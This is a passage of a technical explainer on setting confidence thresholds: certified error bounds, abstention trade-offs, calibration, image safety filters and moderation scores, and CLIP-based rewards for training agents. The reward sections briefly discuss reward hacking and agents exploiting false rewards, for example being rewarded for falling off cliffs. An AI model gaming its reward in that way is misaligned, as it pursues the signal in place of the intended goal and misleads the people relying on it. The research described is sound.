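which means 299 accepted images without an error. The table gives the number of accepted images required for other targets, also at 95% confidence.

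| Error rate to certify | No errors | One error | No errors, 20 thresholds tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 57 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 5,989 |

If the threshold accepts one image in five, getting 299 accepted images takes about 1,500 labelled ones. The images also have to be independent. A video of one traffic light can supply 299 frames, but together they are little more than a single case.

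The last column is higher because each additional threshold tried is another chance of getting a misleading bound. With 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of a misleading bound, the chance of getting at least one is 64%. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same images, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides *δ* by the number of thresholds. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on verifying the written reasoning of language models, proves that if each of *K* bounds fails with probability at most *δ*/*K*, the probability that any fails is at most *δ*. The engineer can then use any threshold whose bound meets the target, and would normally pick the one that accepts the most cases.

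A higher threshold does not always mean fewer errors, so the engineer has to check each threshold separately. In Lucas and colleagues' results, precision fell slightly as the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.8. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends a related conformal method to cases like this.

Other search methods need a smaller correction. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which tries only 13 thresholds for 5,000 calibration images. With a target error rate of 1% and a confidence level of 99.9%, their CIFAR-10 classifier classified 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

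Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the correction for multiple tests by testing thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, usually from strictest to loosest. Each test uses the full *δ*, and the search stops at the first threshold that fails. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most *δ*. The sequence has to start at a threshold that accepts enough calibration images to pass. If the first threshold accepts only 50, it cannot pass a test for a 1% error rate, and the search ends immediately.

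Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, show what happens without these safeguards. They had LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers in words, score 3,000 claims that an object was present in a photograph, one per photograph to keep the cases independent. They randomly split the claims into calibration and test halves 300 times. Each cell of the table gives the share of claims accepted, followed by the share of splits in which the test error exceeded the target. The certified method used 90% confidence.

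| How the threshold was set | Target 5% | Target 10% | Target 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified bound with correction | 7%, 0% | 22%, 0% | 41%, 0% |
| Bound without correction | 32%, 21% | 43%, 11% | 52%, 16% |
| Empirical threshold, no guarantee | 37%, 55% | 45%, 47% | 55%, 48% |

The empirical threshold missed its target about half the time. This is expected because the threshold only just meets the target on the calibration half, and the test half is about as likely to be worse as better. The certified threshold never exceeded the target but accepted far fewer claims, especially at 5%.

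A wider search also requires a stricter correction, which can greatly reduce the share of claims accepted. All three methods in the table use scores that draw on zoomed-in views of the image. Without zooming, the certified method accepted 14% of claims at the 5% target. When Xu and colleagues corrected it as if it had searched 119 combinations of zooming rule and threshold, it accepted only 4%.

A threshold chosen on scores without zooming and then applied to scores with zooming produced an error above the target in every split, because zooming raised the scores of false claims as well as true ones. An engineer who changes the prompt or how the program crops images therefore has to certify the threshold again.

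A system can also meet an error target by accepting almost nothing. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore certifies three quantities together: the error rate, the share of cases accepted and the overall benefit minus a penalty for abstaining. If no candidate threshold meets the requirements, the method reports that the task is infeasible. It requires separate data for training the model, choosing candidate thresholds and certifying them.

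Certifying an error limit for a mixture of propositions does not guarantee that limit for each one. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that with a single overall threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of question groups changed. Certifying each proposition separately solves this but requires much more data. To certify an error rate of at most 1% for each of ten propositions, with 95% confidence that all ten certificates hold, an engineer needs 528 accepted cases per proposition, all without error, or 5,280 in total.

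### The four methods on the same 20 images

The 20 invented traffic-light scores from the calibration example are enough to compare the methods. The nine images with a green light scored 0.16, 0.45, 0.64, 0.82, 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.98. The other 11 scored 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.22, 0.36, 0.55, 0.78 and 0.87.

| Method | Accept threshold | Images accepted | Of these, not green |
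|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 0.45, 0.64, 0.82 or 0.91 | 11, 9, 7 or 5 | 3, 2, 1 or 0 |
| Costs of 100, 10 and 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Conformal, keeping 90% of green lights | 0.16 | 14 | 5 |
| Certified error of at most 1% | None qualifies | 0 | 0 |

Four thresholds tie for the highest accuracy, 80%, but differ greatly in safety. If the machine rejects every proposition that scores below the threshold, its mistakes cost a total of 310 at a threshold of 0.45 and 40 at 0.91, using the same costs as before.

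The cost rule treats the scores as accurate probabilities. It accepts no images, because none scores above 0.99, rejects the four that score below 0.10 and waits on the other 16, for a total cost of 16. Thresholds fitted to these images, accepting at 0.91 or above and rejecting at 0.12 or below, would reduce the total cost to 9. But only five images score 0.91 or above, too few to establish that the light is green 99% of the time at such scores.

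The conformal threshold accepts all nine images in the sample that show a green light, but it also accepts five that don't, so it would be dangerous to use it to decide when a machine can enter the road.

The engineer would need a collection about 60 times larger to certify an error rate of 1% at a threshold of 0.9 fixed in advance. If the proportions stayed the same, the machine would accept 300 of 1,200 images without an error, which is just enough.

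## How much coverage must a system give up to be more accurate?

A system may have to give up most of its coverage to reach a very low error rate. In 2022, a model that answered 70% of questions about photographs correctly had to leave 93% of the questions unanswered to keep its error rate at 1%. The coverage a system must give up depends on its accuracy and on how well its confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Recalibrating the scores often improves that ranking only slightly. Using extra evidence, such as similar images or a closer look at the same image, can help more.

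### A risk-coverage curve from ten images

In this invented example, a model labels ten images and gets seven right. The table lists its answers from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the system accepts that answer and all those above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% |
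| 0.92 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.88 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.83 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.77 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.70 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.62 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.55 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.51 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

A risk-coverage curve plots the last two columns against each other, and an engineer moves along it by changing the threshold. The curve is uneven here, since raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 reduces the number of accepted answers from seven to four but increases the risk from 14% to 25%.

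Researchers usually reduce the curve to one of two numbers. "Coverage at 1% error" is the largest coverage at which the selective risk is no more than 1%. In this example, it is 30%. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Here it is 0.153, the average of the last column, while a random order would give 0.30 on average.

The best possible order puts all the right answers first. For a model with accuracy *a*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the resulting limit in terms of accuracy. Written as a risk at coverage *c*, it is

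$$\text{lowest possible risk}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } c\le a\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{a}{c} & \text{if } c>a\end{cases}$$

With perfect order, the ten images would have an area of 0.065, and coverage at 1% error would be 70%.

A single confident mistake can greatly change coverage at 1% error. If the wrong answer that scored 0.88 had scored 0.60, coverage would be 60%, but if it had scored 0.99, no threshold would meet the 1% error target.

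The area under the risk-coverage curve is less sensitive to one mistake, but it depends on both a model's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares two imaginary models for choosing investments. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Model A is perfectly calibrated and has an area of 0.05, against about 0.23 for model B (lower is better). But an investor who can't tolerate errors could use only model B, by acting on the 40% of answers with a confidence of 0.6.

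Galil and colleagues found a similar case among 523 image classifiers trained or tested on ImageNet. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better area under the risk-coverage curve than ViT-B/32-SAM. But it could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

### How small coverage was in 2022

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, measured these curves for models that answer questions about photographs. The most accurate model, CLIP-ViL, uses CLIP's image encoder. The table shows how many of about 106,000 test questions CLIP-ViL could answer at each of four error rates.

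| Error rate allowed | Model's own confidence | Trained selector | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8% | 15.7% | 65.7% |
| 5% | 34.1% | 37.9% | 71.9% |
| 10% | 54.0% | 55.8% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 87.5% |

The selector is a small network that predicts how accurate an answer is from the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer. It more than doubled coverage at 1% error but made little difference at 20%. At both error levels, coverage was far below what a perfect ranking of answers by accuracy would allow.

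Higher accuracy did not guarantee higher coverage. ViLBERT, an older model, was right 67.5% of the time, less often than CLIP-ViL, but it could answer slightly more of the questions at 1% error (7.5%).

Whitehead and colleagues also scored the models by giving up to 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −100 for a completely wrong answer. CLIP-ViL lost an average of 21.6 points per question when it always answered. With the selector it gained 0.08, and with perfect abstention it would have gained 0.70. Under this penalty, even the best version scored only slightly higher than a system that never answered, which would score 0.

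A more recent test also shows a steep trade-off. On 300 questions about videos, *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports an error rate of 23.6% at almost full coverage and 1.9% (one error in 52 answers) at 17% coverage.

### Why better calibration may not help

The curve depends only on the order in which the system accepts answers, so any recalibration that preserves this order leaves the curve unchanged, as Rabanser and Papernot point out. Lowering every score in the ten-image example by 0.07 would reduce average confidence to 0.70, which matches the accuracy, without changing the curve.

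Some calibration methods make abstention worse. Histogram binning groups similar scores and replaces each with the share of right answers in its group. With groups 0.2 wide, the five highest scores in the example would all become 0.80, because four of the five answers are right. The next three would become 0.67 and the last two 0.50. The scores would then be perfectly calibrated on these images, but no threshold could separate the wrong answer, originally at 0.88, from the four right ones in its group. Coverage at 1% error would fall from 30% to zero.

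Temperature scaling is a partial exception because it can reorder images when there are three or more prompts. The example below converts one from Rabanser and Papernot to CLIP cosines.

| Image | Top prompt's lead over its two rivals | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.010 and 0.010 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second | 0.001 and 0.030 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At a low temperature, confidence depends most on the closest rival, which favours the first image. At a higher temperature, it depends more on the average lead, which is larger for the second image.

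Researchers disagree about how much temperature scaling helps. Galil and colleagues found that it improved the ranking of predictions by confidence for most of their 523 classifiers. Rabanser and Papernot found almost no change in the accuracy-coverage curve for three networks on CIFAR-100, and argue that two predictions swap places in the ranking only when their scores combine in unusual ways. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the curve much more.

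Correcting CLIP's overconfidence could make it slightly worse at deciding when to abstain. Galil and colleagues found that the ranking of predictions by confidence tended to get worse when the fitted temperature was above 1, and the CLIP models plotted by Levine and colleagues needed temperatures of about 1.35 and 1.55. However, most of the 523 models that Galil and colleagues tested were ordinary classifiers, so this needs testing on CLIP itself.

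Calibration methods that can reorder answers more freely can have larger effects. Whitehead and colleagues raised CLIP-ViL's coverage at 1% error from 6.8% to 12.4% with vector scaling, which adjusts each possible answer's raw score separately. But Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it to decide when to abstain, citing a study in which it consistently worsened the ranking of answers.

### Training CLIP's confidence to rank answers

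Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs* that calibration limits how well a model can detect its mistakes. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the precision of the answers above a threshold equals their average confidence, so when that average is 0.9, 10% of those answers are wrong.

The limit comes from how the scores are spread out. A perfectly calibrated model that scored every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0 would detect all its mistakes. When many scores lie between those extremes, as CLIP's do, calibration is not enough to detect them all.

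Huang and colleagues trained a small network to rescale CLIP's raw scores by a different factor for each image. The network takes as input the raw scores, the image vector and the text vector of the predicted class. Its training penalises high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in right ones. The rescaling leaves CLIP's answers the same but can change how answers for different images rank by confidence.

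The table shows results averaged over six datasets, with 16 labelled training images per class. The ranking column gives the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The last column shows how many right answers a system would lose if its threshold rejected 90% of the wrong ones.

| Source of the confidence score | Ranking | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 0.779 | 54% |
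| FeatureClipping, a calibration method | 0.785 | 49% |
| ViLU, which is trained to predict errors | 0.805 | 45% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 0.835 | 40% |

FeatureClipping barely improved the average ranking, and it made the ranking slightly worse on two of the six datasets. The new network improved the ranking on every dataset, but by very different amounts. The ranking rose from 0.650 to 0.788 on satellite images, but only from 0.807 to 0.812 on bird photographs.

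Most of the benefit disappeared for classes the network had not seen in training, where the average ranking rose only from 0.774 to 0.779. Engineers who add new propositions to a system are therefore unlikely to get the main table's gains without labelling images for those propositions.

### Checking an answer against similar images

*Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate CLIP-style model, SigLIP, to decide whether to accept another model's label or caption. The simplest version accepts the text if its cosine similarity to the image is high enough. This works poorly because typical similarities differ between concepts, and two good descriptions of the same image can have quite different similarities to it.

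Their method adds a collection of captioned images as a memory and needs no training:

1. It retrieves the *K* captions whose text vectors are most similar to the image vector.
2. It averages their text vectors, giving more weight to the closest ones. If *t_i* is the vector of caption *i* and *γ_i* is its similarity to the image, the average is

$$m(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\gamma_i\,t_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\gamma_i}$$

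3. It measures the cosine between this average and the vector of the proposed text.
4. It applies a softmax to compare the proposed text with alternatives. For classification, these are the other class names. For captioning, they are copies of the caption with different nouns.

The average acts as an estimate of a correct caption's vector and is more stable than any single caption's vector. The softmax makes scores for different concepts easier to compare. But changing only the nouns in "a car at a green light" does not produce "a car at a red light", so for captions this step would not directly test the colour.

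With a generic collection of about 15 million captioned web images, the area under the curve for captions of COCO photographs fell from 0.136 to 0.109. For captions written by Qwen2.5-VL, a stronger model, the area fell from 0.102 to 0.066. The next table shows the same measure for two classification tasks with different collections.

| Collection used as memory | Breeds of pet | Human actions |
|---|---|---|
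| None | 0.169 | 0.113 |
| Generic web images | 0.114 | 0.088 |
| Training images for the same task | 0.076 | 0.078 |
| Photographs of flowers | 0.228 | 0.232 |

A collection on the wrong subject made abstention worse than having no memory. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that a collection should either be large and general or cover the intended use. You can't tell from the area under the curve how many captions would remain at 1% error, so a user with a strict error limit would still need the full curve.

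### Looking again before abstaining

A system can also examine the same image more closely. Xu and colleagues tested this on claims that an object is present. Their basic score compares the probability the model assigns to the claim when given the real image with the probability it assigns when given a black one. If the score is borderline, the program runs the model on up to five enlarged crops and keeps the highest result. A small object that is hard to see in the full photograph may be clear in a crop.

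Running all five crops for every claim would be slow and would give false claims more chances to get a high score. Running crops only for borderline claims reduces the extra computation to about two model runs per claim. The table gives the share of claims accepted with a certified limit on the error rate.

| Method | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra look | 14% | 23% | 28% |
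| Extra look at borderline claims | 6% | 32% | 42% |

The extra look recovered nine percentage points of coverage at 10% error. At 5% it reduced coverage, because the program also had to choose which scores counted as borderline, and this wider search required a stricter statistical correction.

The guarantee holds only for this corrected version, and only if the candidate limits for "borderline" are set before anyone looks at the calibration claims.

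Xu and colleagues also tested claims from captions that LLaVA-1.5 had written itself, and 21% of these claims were false. At 10% error, the extra look raised certified coverage from 24% to 34%. At 5%, neither method could certify any claims, and at 20% the extra look made almost no difference.

Using CLIP to pick the five crops most similar to the object's name raised the probability of ranking a true claim above a false one to 0.88, compared with 0.86 for a fixed grid of crops and 0.82 without crops.

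Zooming in is less suited to claims such as "the cup is left of the plate", since the model may see both objects clearly and still confuse their positions. For these claims, Xu and colleagues mirrored the image, which makes a true claim false, and checked whether the model then gave the claim a lower probability. This raised the ranking score from 0.57 to 0.77. Turning images upside down to test "above" and "below" worked no better than chance, probably because such images look unnatural to the model.

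### Who handles the undecided cases?

Abstaining appears to have little downside in these studies because they don't measure the burden of dealing with the undecided cases. Whitehead and colleagues' system replies "I don't know", which leaves a blind user, an example they give, without an answer. Sarkar and colleagues' system discards rejected captions, and Xu and colleagues' withholds any claim still too uncertain after the extra look. Huang and colleagues and Galil and colleagues ran their tests offline on existing datasets, so nobody had to handle the cases below the threshold.

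If a person takes over, their mistakes count too. With coverage *c*, selective risk *r* and an error rate *h* for the person, the overall error rate is

$$c\,r+(1-c)\,h$$

Suppose a person who is wrong 5% of the time handles the questions that CLIP-ViL's selector rejects. At 1% selective risk, the person would answer 84 of every 100 questions, and the overall error rate would be 4.4%. Allowing 10% selective risk would reduce the person's share to 44 questions but raise the overall error rate to 7.8%. The better choice depends on what the person's time costs.

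The rejected questions may also be harder for people than the average question. Whitehead and colleagues found that some were ambiguous or impossible to answer from the image, so people's usual error rate could underestimate how often they would get these questions wrong.

Rabanser and Papernot warn that a system may abstain more often for some groups of people than for others, and that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse not to serve those groups. They recommend checking results separately for each group and documenting what happens when the system abstains.

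## What do badly set thresholds do in image filters and reward signals?

An image filter blocks harmless pictures if its threshold is too low and lets harmful ones through if it is too high. A threshold that is too low does more lasting damage when the score serves as a reward for training an agent, because the agent learns to repeat whatever earned the false reward. In one video-game experiment, agents without step-by-step rewards reached the exit in every run, but agents given such rewards, some of them false, reached it in only 73% of runs.

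### How the Stable Diffusion safety checker decides

Stable Diffusion generates images from text. Its safety checker is a CLIP-based filter that examines each picture before the user sees it. In the code published by Hugging Face (2023), the checker measures the cosine similarity between the image and 17 stored vectors, one for each unwanted concept. Each concept *c* has its own threshold *θ_c*. The checker flags the image if, for at least one concept,

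$$\cos(v(x),t_c)-\theta_c+a>0$$

The strictness adjustment *a* is normally zero. Before testing the 17 concepts, the program compares the image with three "special care" vectors, each with its own threshold. If the image exceeds any of these thresholds, *a* becomes 0.01, which in effect lowers all 17 concept thresholds by 0.01. A special-care match doesn't block the image by itself.

Suppose a concept has a threshold of 0.20 and an image has a cosine of 0.195 with it. The image passes if the adjustment *a* is zero, but the checker flags it if *a* is 0.01. Such a small change has a larger effect than its size suggests because CLIP's cosines lie so close together. According to a comment in the code, increasing the adjustment strengthens the filter "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering benign images".

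Separate thresholds make sense because typical cosines differ between concepts. But a comment in Bumblebee, a software library with its own version of the checker, describes these thresholds as "hand-engineered". A hand-set threshold has no known error rate until someone tests it on labelled images. According to the model card in Hugging Face's *sd nsfw*, the developers also hide the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. A user whose harmless picture is blocked therefore can't look up which concept it resembled.

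False alarms also add up over the 17 tests. If each test wrongly flagged 1% of harmless images, and the mistakes were independent, the checker would flag 16% of harmless images.

### False alarms and missed images

Boykis (2022) reports that the filter blocked generated pictures of dolphins. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) rejected the filter for research on image editing because of its "high false positive rate", but considered it suitable for warning users and hiding potentially inappropriate pictures.

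*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) tested the checker on 1,992 generated images, 295 of them unsafe, after discarding those that two human labellers disagreed about. The checker matched the labels on 80.2% of the images, whereas a filter that passed everything would have matched on 85.2%. The checker made about 394 mistakes. At most 295 of these were missed unsafe images, so it must have flagged at least 99 harmless images, or about 6% of the harmless ones.

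*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reported an even worse result after comparing three filters with human labels on 400 generated images. The Stable Diffusion checker agreed with the human labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5% and the Moderation API on 89.2%.

*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) reports that the checker also misses many unsafe images, flagging only 40% of those that people had marked unsafe. The paper notes that the checker focuses mainly on sexual content and is likely to miss other harms, such as violence. Shifting all the thresholds together can reduce either false alarms or missed images, but it increases the other. Reducing both would require better scores or better-chosen thresholds for individual concepts.

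Whether false alarms or missed unsafe images matter more depends on the use. *UnsafeBench* (2024) suggests that platforms may care more about missed images. In its tests on hateful images, one classifier missed 30.6% and had a false-alarm rate of 16.6%, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and had a false-alarm rate of 42.5%.

If 1% of 100,000 uploaded images were hateful, GPT-4V would catch 162 more of them than the other classifier but wrongly flag about 25,600 more harmless images, or 158 for each extra catch. If half the uploads were hateful, there would be only 1.6 more false alarms for each extra catch. A platform can't choose between the two classifiers without knowing what share of its uploads are hateful.

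### Are moderation scores probabilities?

OpenAI's free Moderation API gives developers a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm. Earlier documentation, quoted in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, said the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a model for text and images with calibrated scores. OpenAI said these scores "more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation and would be more consistent across future models.

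In its current guide, OpenAI describes each score as the model's confidence and gives no recommended thresholds. It advises developers to start with the model's yes-or-no flag, and to treat the scores as signals for their own policy instead of blocking content automatically. It warns that developers may need to recalibrate policies based on the scores as the company upgrades the model.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports test results only for text. These results measure how well the scores rank harmful text above harmless text, not how well the scores are calibrated. Developers who want to read image scores as probabilities therefore have to check calibration on their own labelled images.

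The model assesses hate and harassment only in text, so it returns a score of 0 in those categories for an image sent without text. A program that treated that 0 as a probability would classify the image as certainly free of hateful content.

A correct score is also not enough to decide whether to block an image. In one of the guide's examples, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The frame may well depict violence, but a film site would probably want to show it.

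Some developers apply a single threshold to all categories. Mozilla.ai's *openai moderation guardrail* describes a tool that blocks content if OpenAI flags it or if the highest category score exceeds 0.5. Users can lower this threshold to block borderline content. Even with calibrated scores, 0.5 is the right threshold only if false alarms and missed violations are equally harmful.

### How a CLIP score trains an agent

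To train an agent by reinforcement learning, an engineer needs a program that detects success and rewards it. This program can be hard to write, especially when the agent has many different goals. The engineer can instead describe the goal in words and use CLIP to score how well the current camera image or screen matches it.

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), Baumli, Baveja and colleagues tried this in a simulated home and on an emulated Android phone. Their program applies a softmax to the cosines for the agent's goal and other possible goals. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its goal scores above a cut-off *β*, and 0 otherwise. An attempt ends when the agent gets a reward of 1 or runs out of time.

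Baumli and colleagues applied different values of *β* to recorded attempts in the simulated home and measured how precision traded off against recall. Larger CLIP models improved this trade-off, and agents trained with them also achieved more of their real goals. But testing on recorded attempts doesn't measure how an agent would behave after training at each value of *β*, because each agent might learn to visit different places.

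The agents received more rewards than their real success justified, but that success rose along with the rewards. Within the training budget, Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking, in which rewards keep rising while real success falls.

### Why false rewards hurt more than missed ones

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that CLIP rewards can make an agent perform worse than it would without guidance. They gave agents written walkthroughs for three games and used fine-tuned CLIP models to reward the agents for following each instruction. In Minigrid, where the agent must visit objects in the right order, one version of these rewards lowered the score from 24.9 to 12.4.

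The models gave high scores to recordings played backwards, to instructions with "do not" added, and to two-part tasks with the parts in the wrong order. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs. The older reward methods also kept rewarding agents for the same instruction until the total reached a cap, so small false rewards could add up. The program then moved on to the next instruction, even if the agent had never completed the current one.

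Huang and colleagues also tested simulated rewards in part of *Montezuma's Revenge*, using the agent's exact position in the game. All agents in this table also received a bonus for exploring new situations. The last column is the area under the reward curve, which is higher when an agent learns faster.

| Rewards for following the walkthrough | Runs that reached the exit | Area under the curve |
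|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small rewards also paid near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Rewards paid in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

An agent that gets no walkthrough rewards is like one whose program misses every success. It was somewhat slower but still reached the exit in every run. When the program gave rewards in any order, agents kept pursuing the reward for "walk left to the door" even though they didn't have the key.

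Huang and colleagues explain the difference mathematically. Let *V\*(s)* be the most future reward that an agent could really earn from situation *s*, and let *h(s)* be an estimate based on the CLIP rewards. False rewards make *h* too high and missed rewards make it too low. Training with these estimates can leave the agent short of the best possible performance. The part of the shortfall that comes from the estimates is at most

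$$(1-\lambda)\gamma\left(\mathbb E_{\text{best}}\sum_{t\ge1}(\lambda\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{agent}}\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big]\right)$$

where *γ* discounts later rewards, *λ* is between 0 and 1 and sets how little weight the estimates get, and *Ṽ\** is the most the agent could earn under the altered rewards.

Missed rewards increase the first sum, which covers the situations that the best possible agent would visit. False rewards increase the second sum, which covers the situations that the agent visits during training. Training steers the agent towards situations where *h* is high, including those where *h* is wrong. If the estimates are cautious enough everywhere, the second sum is never positive.

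A larger upper bound doesn't prove that an agent will do worse. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their games, where real rewards are very rare, may overstate the harm from false rewards. Rewarding partial success can sometimes help an agent explore.

### A one-time reward above a threshold

Their remedy gives a reward for each instruction only once, and only if the similarity exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold with a conformal quantile on recordings that match their instructions, aiming to accept at least 90% of such pairs. Their pseudocode appears to use the 90th percentile of the matching pairs' scores, which would accept only about 10% of the pairs, but the reported recall of 95–98% fits the stated aim.

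Like any conformal threshold set on true cases, this one limits missed rewards but not false ones, which do more harm. A second correction therefore reduces the reward for instructions that the model recognises suspiciously often:

$$r=\max\big(\mathbf 1[s\ge\hat q]-f,\;0\big)$$

Here *s* is the similarity score, *q̂* is the threshold, and the bracket equals 1 if *s* reaches *q̂*. The correction *f* is the share of steps in the previous training round at which the instruction's score reached the threshold. If that share was 60%, the reward falls from 1 to 0.4.

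The table shows game scores for the version that judges only the latest frame. Higher is better, and the scales differ between games.

| Rewards added to the game's own | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Original CLIP reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| One-time CLIP reward above a threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
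| The same with the frequency correction | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Both corrections and the exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The one-time reward more than doubled the score in Minigrid. But with both corrections, CLIP rewards clearly outperformed the exploration bonus by itself only in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Crafter, a survival game, every version with CLIP rewards did worse than an agent without them. The frequency correction made things worse there because it penalised actions the agent has to repeat, such as drinking water.

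### Why 98% precision was not enough

In Crafter, only 2% of the rewards given on validation data were false (98% precision). Huang and colleagues attribute the agents' poor results to false rewards in situations unlike the validation data.

A threshold with high precision on a balanced validation set can give mostly false rewards when success is rare. Suppose the set has 500 matching and 500 non-matching pairs, and the threshold accepts 490 of the matching pairs and 10 of the others. Precision is then 98%. If an untrained agent completes an instruction at only one step in 1,000, the same error rates mean that about 20 steps in 1,000 would qualify for a false reward and one for a correct reward, so precision would be about 5%. Rewarding the agent only once wouldn't solve this, because the first reward would usually be false.

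Training can then reduce precision further. If the key is 200 steps away and a cliff edge that scores too high is only ten steps away, the agent will probably find the cliff edge first. It earns a reward there, returns more often and has less reason to look for the key. An error that affected one image in 1,000 during validation can become the agent's main source of reward.

False rewards may not be the only reason for the poor results in Crafter. Huang and colleagues say that the fixed walkthrough also hindered agents, for example by not telling them what to do when zombies attacked. The reported 98% precision may also be too high. For the two tests with this precision, they report F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.85 and 0.76. Together with the reported recall, those scores would imply precision of about 76% and 62% if all the measures covered the same pooled cases.

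### Thresholds in 2026

*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold *θ* at a chosen quantile of the scores that a simulated robot receives during its first 10,000 steps. The robot has learned little by then, so most of these scores are background noise. The program turns each later score *s* into a reward of σ(*κ*(*s* − *θ*)), where *κ* controls how sharply the reward rises.

For example, with *θ* = 0.25 and *κ* = 100, a score of 0.22 gives a reward of 0.05 and a score of 0.28 gives a reward of 0.95. Without this step, the robot took longer to learn to open a door, and its performance at pressing a button collapsed during training.

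A threshold based on early failures addresses false rewards more directly than one based on successes, and it needs no labels. But it reflects only what the robot sees in its first 10,000 steps, and training may later take the robot to new situations that score too high. The small rewards below the threshold can also add up. At 0.05 per step, 1,000 steps without progress would give about the same total reward as 53 steps at 0.95.

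In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a threshold to choose training examples for a real robot arm. A video model generates imagined attempts at tasks such as stacking blocks, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B judges whether each attempt succeeded. The robot's control model then learns from the accepted attempts. When the judge only answered "yes" or "no", its verdicts on 40 attempts labelled by people were as follows.

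| What happened | Judged a success | Judged a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

Eight of the 23 accepted attempts (35%) were failures. Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. They report that this significantly reduced false successes on the same 40 attempts. The sample is too small to estimate the error rate precisely, since eight mistakes on 18 failures are compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 69%.

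A strict threshold does little harm here because the program generates 500 imagined attempts per task in each round, so enough remain even if it discards some that succeeded. The robot would, however, learn to imitate any failure that got through. After two rounds, the robot's average success rate rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for training on successful real attempts alone. Guo and colleagues did not test how much of this gain depended on the threshold.

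Raising the threshold helps less when the images don't show whether the task is complete. *OSReward* (2026) tested eight models that judge computer-using agents from screenshots. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, 88% of the judges' errors were failed attempts marked as successes. The false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% for attempts longer than 16 steps, because the last five screenshots didn't show whether the agent had finished everything.

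### Why one threshold cannot suit both uses

In a filter that protects viewers, the worse error is usually missing a harmful image. In a reward signal, it is usually accepting a failure as a success. If the scores are calibrated and the worse error is nine times as bad as the other in both cases, the filter should block an image when the probability of harm is above 0.1, and the training program should give a reward only when the probability of success is above 0.9. Swapping these thresholds would let many harmful images through the filter and reward the agent for many failures.

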